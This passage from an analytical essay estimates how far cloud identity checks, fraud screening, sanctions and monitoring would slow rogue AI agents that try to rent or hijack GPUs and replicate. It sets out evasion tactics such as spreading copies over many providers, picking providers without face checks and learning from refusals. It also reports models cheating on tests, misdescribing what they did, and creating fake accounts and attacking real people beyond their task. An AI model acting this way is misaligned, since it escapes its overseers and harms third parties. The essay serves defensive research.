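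The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark quotes in *Import AI 467*, says $250,000 a year is 15 times the current spot price of renting an Nvidia H100 GPU, which makes that price about $1.90 an hour. At that price, $187,861 would have rented about 15 H100s for the 280 days, and $20.3 million about 1,600, if the agents had bought nothing else.

Many of the sellers had little to offer. Of 910 hosts that advertised services on Base, only 474 still asked for payment when the researchers contacted them. These figures exclude direct cryptocurrency payments to hosting companies, which an agent can also make, but they don't suggest that a large supply of computing power has developed for customers without a human owner.

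### Sanctions on hosts that ignore complaints

Governments began a series of sanctions against bulletproof hosts in 2025:

- In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia acted against a Russia-based host that had supported the LockBit ransomware gang, as Bruce (2025) announced in *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*.
- In July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host and four of its leaders. The Hacker News' *Russian Bulletproof Hosting* (2025) reports that the sanctions also covered its British branch.
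- In November 2025, the same three governments targeted a network of Russian hosting companies that had ignored abuse reports and requests from the police, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US, UK, Australia Target Russian backed Cybercrime Infrastructure, US Targets Criminal Networks* (2026).
- In July 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned a company that rented servers and private network connections to ransomware gangs.

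The last case is the most useful for judging how lenient hosts survive. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*, the company had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, promising to keep no logs and not to cooperate with the police. European police took down its website and other infrastructure in May 2026, about 12 years after the advertising began. The FBI then published an advisory on the company's techniques so that businesses could better detect and prevent attacks.

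This company didn't own all its machines. Its administrator used false names to buy infrastructure from other companies, which might otherwise have refused him because of earlier abuse complaints. Better identity checks on customers who resell servers could therefore cut off many criminals at once, along with any rogue agents using the same servers. In this case, though, a human using false names got past the checks these companies had.

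US sanctions work through a host's suppliers and banks. The sanctions freeze any of the host's property under US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with it, and the Treasury can fine people who break the rules unknowingly. Sanctions have less effect on a host that keeps its machines, money and customers in Russia, which the US State Department accuses of sheltering cybercriminals. But such a host would have trouble obtaining GPUs, because US export controls bar sales of advanced chips to Russia.

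All four actions targeted companies accused of serving criminals. But a host that answers complaints and lets customers sign up without identification may not be breaking any rule, because the US government never finalized its 2024 proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers.

### Could anyone lock down the supply of GPUs?

People who study autonomous replication disagree about how hard it would be to keep rogue agents from getting computing power. Some think governments would struggle to stop the agents from committing crimes but could fairly easily stop them from paying for GPUs. They add that an operation becomes easier to detect as it grows. If governments could agree to slow the leading AI companies, they could presumably also agree to restrict rogue agents' access to computing power.

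Others reply that there are too many GPUs around the world to control, including gaming cards as well as data-centre GPUs, and that nobody tracks most of them. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, a few countries with looser rules would be enough to keep agents running. Agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest.

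The strength of each argument depends on the size of the model. The table shows the minimum number of GPUs needed to hold the weights, and the rent at $1.90 an hour per data-centre GPU.

| Model size (memory for the weights) | 80 GB data-centre GPUs | Rent per day | 24 GB gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 GB | 1 | $46 | 3 |
| 1,000 GB | 13 | $590 | 42 |
| 10,000 GB | 125 | $5,700 | 417 |

A single gaming computer with three graphics cards could run the smallest model, so nobody could realistically keep it off all the world's GPUs. The model in the middle row, about the size of today's top open models, needs two standard eight-GPU servers, which many GPU rental firms have. One participant in the debate reported renting three such servers a week earlier without any KYC check, enough for a trillion-parameter model with plenty of memory to spare.

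That is one person's experience, and if they paid with an ordinary bank card, the bank had already checked their identity. An agent would need a provider that was equally lenient about identity and accepted a payment method the agent could use. Eight-GPU servers that meet both conditions are probably much rarer than those that meet only one.

Several of the routes in the second argument also require people to buy GPUs from shops, take deliveries, or set up a fake company. An agent with no human accomplice couldn't use these routes or plug in a machine it had bought. It would have to rent hardware that someone else had already installed, which leaves fewer sellers for governments to regulate.

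Large operations are easier to detect than small ones mainly when they run on a single provider. A hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model would need 1,300 data-centre GPUs and cost about $59,000 a day. One provider would notice a new customer of that size. But if the agents spread the copies over 50 providers, each would see a customer with 26 GPUs, much like a small AI company. Someone would have to compare records across providers to find the whole operation, and few do that now.

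Rising prices could limit rogue agents even without any controls. Patel expects companies to bid up the price of GPUs a lot as AI models get better at valuable work. A rogue agent would have to outbid them while also losing money on closed accounts and failed sign-ups. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day, by publishing over 2,000 blog posts. That wouldn't pay to rent one H100 even at today's prices, though newer agents can probably earn more, and crime may be more profitable than blogging.

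The two sides partly agree. Those who think a complete lockdown would fail accept that governments could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that the agents' position would get worse over time. Qu and colleagues similarly write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". The sceptics have the better case about a few small agents, while the other side is more convincing about large populations, provided that governments and providers coordinate. So far they have aimed their rules at Chinese buyers and criminal hosts, and a customer who wants two servers falls well below the thresholds.

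### Machines the agent hijacks

An agent that breaks into other people's computers needs no account, as in Palisade's replication experiment. Clark reports that the AI worm from the University of Toronto and other institutions found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and then copied itself successfully 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for a complete attack. The researchers had given the worm special tools for each stage, including the copying, so an agent without them might do worse.

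The worm ran an open model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could cut it off and it didn't have to pay for servers.

If the hijacked computer is in its owner's office, nearly all of a cloud provider's defenses do not apply, including identity checks, CAPTCHAs, fraud scores, quotas and bans. Protection then depends on how well the owner has secured the machine and whether they notice someone else using the GPU. A victim of the agent can still complain to the machine's internet provider, which can contact the owner or cut the connection.

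An agent that takes over a rented cloud server avoids only the sign-up checks. As with any stolen account, the quota and the provider's monitoring still apply, and the provider can contact the customer, who will probably want the intruder removed.

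## How much would these defenses lower the success rates measured in sandboxes?

Nobody appears to have measured this directly by having the same agent attempt the whole job in a sandbox and then against a provider's working defenses. AISI lists no such test among its blog posts up to the end of October 2026. Even without defenses, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, nobody had run RepliBench's tasks as a single pipeline.

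The size of the drop therefore has to be estimated. Under one set of assumptions, an agent that succeeds half the time in a sandbox would succeed in about 3% of attempts against real defenses. Over twenty attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once could range from about 3%, if whatever blocks one attempt blocks them all, to 46%, if the attempts are independent.

### A worked estimate

To get a usable account, an agent must do the technical work, pass the identity check, pass the fraud screening, and keep the account open long enough. The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of these four steps. The values below are invented to show how the calculation works.

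| Step | Assumed chance | Attempts still succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole job when nobody is defending | 0.5 | 50% |
| Passes the identity check | 0.3 | 15% |
| Passes fraud screening | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Keeps the account long enough | 0.4 | 3% |

"Long enough" depends on the agent's aim. Copying its weights to another server might take hours, while earning back the rent might take weeks.

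The chance of passing each step should be calculated only for attempts that passed the earlier steps, which may not be typical of all attempts. Suppose half of all agents are skilled and pass each of two checks 90% of the time, while the other half pass each check 10% of the time. Either check alone would stop half of all agents. Together, they would let 41% through, rather than the 25% you would get by multiplying one half by one half, because most agents that reach the second check are skilled.

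The error can also be in the opposite direction. An agent with a stolen identity may pass sign-up checks easily, but the provider may close its account sooner than average because the victim complains.

### Why an average task score can't be the starting figure

The calculation has to start with the success rate for the whole job, which can be far from an average. In Palisade Research's experiment, the larger Qwen model took full control of the target machine in 64% of runs, its helper agent found the model files in 26%, and 19% ended with a working copy.

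If someone had tested these three stages separately, starting each from a point where the previous one had succeeded, the scores would have been about 64%, 41% and 73%. Their average of 59% is about three times the real success rate of 19%.

Scores that allow several tries also can't be used as the chance of success on a single attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but that score counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. An agent with a 7% chance of success per attempt would score 52% on that measure. Putting 0.52 into the calculation and then allowing for twenty attempts would count the retries twice.

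Success rates may also be lower for later copies than for the first. When copies of the larger Qwen model attacked further machines, the success rate fell to 9% for the second machine and 6% for the third. Those machines had different flaws, so the copies weren't necessarily less capable.

### Which assumption matters most

Doubling any one of the four values doubles the result, so the value with the widest plausible range matters most. The next table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

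| Value changed | Range | Chance per attempt | Chance over 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox success | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.2% to 4.8% | 21% to 63% |
| Identity check | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1% to 10% | 2% to 88% |
| Fraud screening | 0.1 to 0.99 | 0.6% to 5.9% | 11% to 71% |
| Keeping the account | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.75% to 6.8% | 14% to 75% |

The sandbox range roughly matches what Palisade measured for the larger Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.6. The fraud range comes from the invented filter that flagged 90% of typical fraudsters and 1% of honest customers. The range for keeping the account is a guess.

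The identity check has by far the widest range of possible effects, because a good live face check might stop nearly every attempt, while many providers don't ask for a document or a face at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* named passing identity checks, keeping copies running and getting past realistic security among the few areas where models still fell well short in 2025.

The effect of the assumed value of 0.3 also depends on which providers the agent chooses. Suppose 30% of providers have no identity check and the other 70% have one the agent can never pass. Picking providers at random gives the agent a 3% chance of success per attempt and a 46% chance over twenty independent attempts. Using only the providers without a check raises those chances to 10% and 88%. Sign-up forms are public, so the agent could probably learn which providers require a face check before wasting many attempts.

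Better models could raise the sandbox figure from 0.5 to at most 1, which would only double the result. They could have a larger effect if they also got better at passing the other three defenses. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match the hacking skills of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027. That would raise the sandbox figure for an agent that carries its own weights, but the agent still wouldn't have a face to show in an identity check.

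### When repeated attempts help

The 46% figure assumes that each of the twenty attempts has an independent 3% chance of success, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Real attempts by one agent would have a lot in common, and the chance that at least one succeeds depends heavily on what they share.

| How the attempts relate to each other | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
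|---|---|
| Independent | 46% |
| All succeed or fail together | 3% |
| One agent in ten has a payment method that works, and succeeds 30% of the time; the rest never do | 10% |
| Each refusal halves the chance of the next attempt | 6% |
| Each refusal raises the chance of the next attempt by a tenth | 84% |

The first three rows all average 0.6 successes per twenty attempts. When attempts are linked, most agents get no accounts and a few get many. In the second row, 3% of agents would get all twenty. Linking therefore makes any particular agent less likely to get started, but it doesn't reduce the average number of new accounts, which determines whether a large population grows.

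**Shared traces.** The fourth row is fairly realistic for repeated attempts at one company, because a provider can link new sign-ups to a device or card it has already refused. It is less realistic for attempts spread over many companies, unless those companies buy fraud scores from the same vendor or share lists of refused customers.

If one provider's bank rejects a stolen card because the issuer has blocked it, the card will probably fail at every other provider too. An agent with only one way to pay therefore has only one chance to get past the payment step, however many accounts it tries to open. Similarly, repeated attempts don't help an agent that can't pass a face check if every provider it can reach requires one.

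**Learning.** An agent can also use a refusal to find out what went wrong. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result from hacking tests, in which one AI model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress. Fraud teams can limit what an agent learns from a refusal by not giving customers a reason. The NCSC's November guidance similarly recommends error messages that contain nothing an attacking agent could use to plan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. But vague refusals frustrate honest customers, who can't tell what to correct.

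If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, an agent needs an average of 33 attempts to succeed once. If each attempt costs $20, that comes to about $670. An agent with $200 could afford only ten attempts instead of 20, which lowers its chance of at least one success from 46% to 26%.

The cost also depends on where attempts fail. A refused form may cost pennies, while a suspended account can mean losing prepaid credit. In the worked example, 4.5% of attempts open a working account but lose it too soon, and 3% succeed. The agent would therefore lose an average of one and a half accounts for every one that lasts. If each lost account held $200 in credit, each success would cost an average of $300 more.

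The NCSC recommends that defenders slow down account creation and place decoys where no legitimate user would go, partly to use up an agent's time and budget. A decoy could do this even if the agent eventually recognizes it.

Repeated runs in security tests suggest that the outcomes of a model's attempts can be very strongly correlated. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An average success rate across the three models would have been wrong for each of them, and giving GPT-5.6 Sol more attempts under the same conditions would probably have achieved little.

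### Security tests with and without defenders

The most comparable evidence also comes from cybersecurity. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. In one set of tests, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, pieces of text hidden on the machines as proof of entry.

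| Defense | Flags taken on a 6-machine network | Flags taken on a 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of all the machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding one machine hardly helped on the larger network, because the attacker could use other machines with the same weakness. Similarly, one strict provider would do little to stop an agent that could use more lenient ones.

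The agent that controlled all the machines stopped the attack completely, with model costs between $1.31 and $6.41. A cloud provider has comparable power over its own machines because it can switch off any of them.

But a cloud provider couldn't use that power in the same way. On the 30-machine network, the successful defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. Real customers would have lost their service, but this didn't lower the defense's score. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the two defender models, so an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

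The team also used two more complex networks built for professional training. On a military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender, but none when a defender was present. On a company network, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attack by a factor of three.

Alias Robotics' own model did much worse on the company network, although it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did. It locked itself out and never changed the passwords, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defense. A provider that detects an agent quickly still has to close the right account.

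*Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), is more useful for judging whether attempts are linked. They ran 20 attacks against AI defenders, using five attacker profiles and two defender models. All ten attacks on a company network succeeded, and all ten on a military network ended in a successful defense or a stalemate.

The overall success rate was 50%, but the outcome depended entirely on the network, so a second attempt on the same network would not raise the chance of success to 75%. If cloud providers differ in the same way, an agent would gain little from trying the same company again and a lot from trying a different one.

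Time limits may have helped the defenders. In the earlier study, an attacker with no opposition needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military-grade network, but sessions in the follow-up lasted only about six hours. Balassone and colleagues think longer sessions wouldn't have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans. A more capable model might have found other approaches to try.

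None of these studies shows that defenders generally do better than attackers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. Defenders fixed flaws in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got in 28.3% of the time, but the defenders' advantage disappeared under operational constraints. Cloud providers work under such constraints because they have to keep honest customers online.

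The agent's speed also matters. The median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. A security team that always cut off the attacker after 24 hours would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs but fewer than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. An agent's chance of keeping an account long enough to finish can therefore rise even if the provider's response time stays the same.

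Dividing the defended result by the undefended one gives a multiplier from 0 to about 1, depending on the network and the defense. This range is too wide to support the 0.4 in the worked example or any other single value. The tests also involved break-ins, so they don't measure the multipliers for identity checks and fraud screening. They mainly show that the same comparison is possible for cloud accounts.

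### A study that could measure the drop

Researchers could answer much of this question by letting AI agents try to rent computers from real providers that had agreed to take part. The study would need several kinds of provider, including a large cloud, a GPU rental firm and a cheap hosting company, because an average from large clouds alone would leave out the providers an agent would most likely use.

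At each provider, a few oversight staff would know about the study and have a list of the test accounts. They could stop a test at any time and would keep its results out of the data that trains the provider's fraud filter. The people who review sign-ups and abuse reports wouldn't know which accounts were in the study, since they might look harder if they did.

The agents would get a fixed budget, a spending cap on every account, and a harmless program to install in place of their own weights. Each agent would also attempt the same job in a sandbox copy of the provider with the defenses switched off. The success rate in the sandbox would be the first number in the calculation.

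For each defense, the researchers would record:

- how many attempts reached it and how many passed
- whether software or a person made the decision
- how long the decision took
- what each failure cost the agent

For accounts that opened, they would also record the time to suspension and what triggered it, such as an alert, a complaint or an unpaid bill. They would have to follow every account for perhaps 60 days and define "long enough" in advance, so that they couldn't choose whichever cut-off gave the most striking result.

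The results should come from the provider's records, not from the agents' own accounts of what they did. In AISI's cheating tests, models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Even 200 full attempts would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the worked example were right, they would produce about 15 open accounts, of which six would last. Six successes in 200 would be consistent with a true rate between about 1.4% and 6.4%, and 15 accounts would be too few to learn much about monitoring.

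The oversight staff could open another 100 accounts and hand them to agents. If 40 of those survived, the researchers could estimate the survival rate for such accounts at roughly 31% to 50%. Accounts that agents open themselves might survive at a different rate, so the study would still need the full attempts as a check.

To find out how closely attempts are linked, some agents would each make a series of 20 attempts, keeping the same payment method and their notes on earlier refusals. If attempts are independent and each has a 3% chance of success, about nine of 20 series should contain at least one success. If only one or two did, the attempts would be strongly linked. Comparing these agents with others that start each attempt without notes would show how much agents learn from refusals.

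The study would also need honest customers for comparison. *PocketAgents* (2026), a test of AI agents that defend a small network, couldn't estimate a false positive rate because every trial contained an attack. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that serve a bank's customers, has a better design because it matches the fraud attempts with similar requests from legitimate customers. It also includes a baseline that always refuses or escalates, which would block every fraud but be useless to a bank. *FraudBench* registered its predictions in advance, and a cloud study should do the same.

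Human testers with the same budget and materials would make another useful comparison. If they passed as rarely as the agents, the defenses would be stopping fraud in general. If they passed much more often, the difference would show how much lacking a body or a human helper lowers an agent's pass rate.

Bans usually start with a complaint, but harmless agents would have no victims to complain about them. To test the complaint process, the researchers could file realistic complaints about some of the test accounts through the provider's ordinary abuse form.

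Any result would soon be out of date, because both models and fraud filters change. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real systems, ties each evaluation to a snapshot of the systems and scoring rules and gives credit for partial progress. A cloud study should do both. Partial credit matters because an agent that gets as far as requesting a GPU has shown more capability than one that can't finish the sign-up form.

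### Legal and safety problems

A provider can agree to receive false sign-ups, but it can't consent for the bank, phone company or identity-checking firm that a sign-up may also reach. Banks have their own legal duty to verify customers, and in many countries it is a crime to make or possess a forged identity document, even for research. Using a real person's stolen details would be unacceptable.

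The researchers could get consent from those companies too, or have the provider send its test sign-ups to closed versions of the companies' systems. Document and face checks could take place in a laboratory, with official test documents like the fakes used in the US government's Maryland tests. This would make the study legal and safe but somewhat less realistic, mostly at the identity check, where the estimate is least certain.

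Staff might object to a secret test of their work. The provider could tell them that tests will happen during the year without saying when, and agree not to use the results to judge individual employees.

The more serious danger is that the agents could harm people outside the experiment. AISI's agents created fake GitHub accounts and targeted real people when their task was only to solve a challenge on a simulated network. An agent refused by a participating provider might likewise sign up with a company that hadn't agreed to take part, or look for someone else's account to take over. The researchers would have to restrict its internet access to an approved list of sites, watch it live, and be able to shut it down immediately.

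Those limits would remove some options that a rogue agent would have, so the measured pass rates might be too low. The most capable models would also be the hardest to test safely. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models did.

The records would need protection too. A full transcript of a successful sign-up would show fraudsters how to get through, and a model trained on it could get better at passing the checks. The researchers could publish pass rates and times for each type of defense, keep the providers anonymous, and give the details only to the companies that need to fix weaknesses.

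Smaller tests have been run with the owner's consent. When AISI had models probe its own cloud platform, its monitoring flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and some unexpected traffic, so the exercise tested the monitoring as well as the models. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's public code, because tests in synthetic environments give only a limited picture of real use.

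A single provider could start with the easiest part by placing agents in 100 accounts that its own staff had opened, having them run an ordinary language model, and counting how many accounts its abuse team closed within 60 days. This would not require forged documents or another company's consent. It would replace one guess in the calculation with a measurement, though the value for identity checks would remain the most uncertain.
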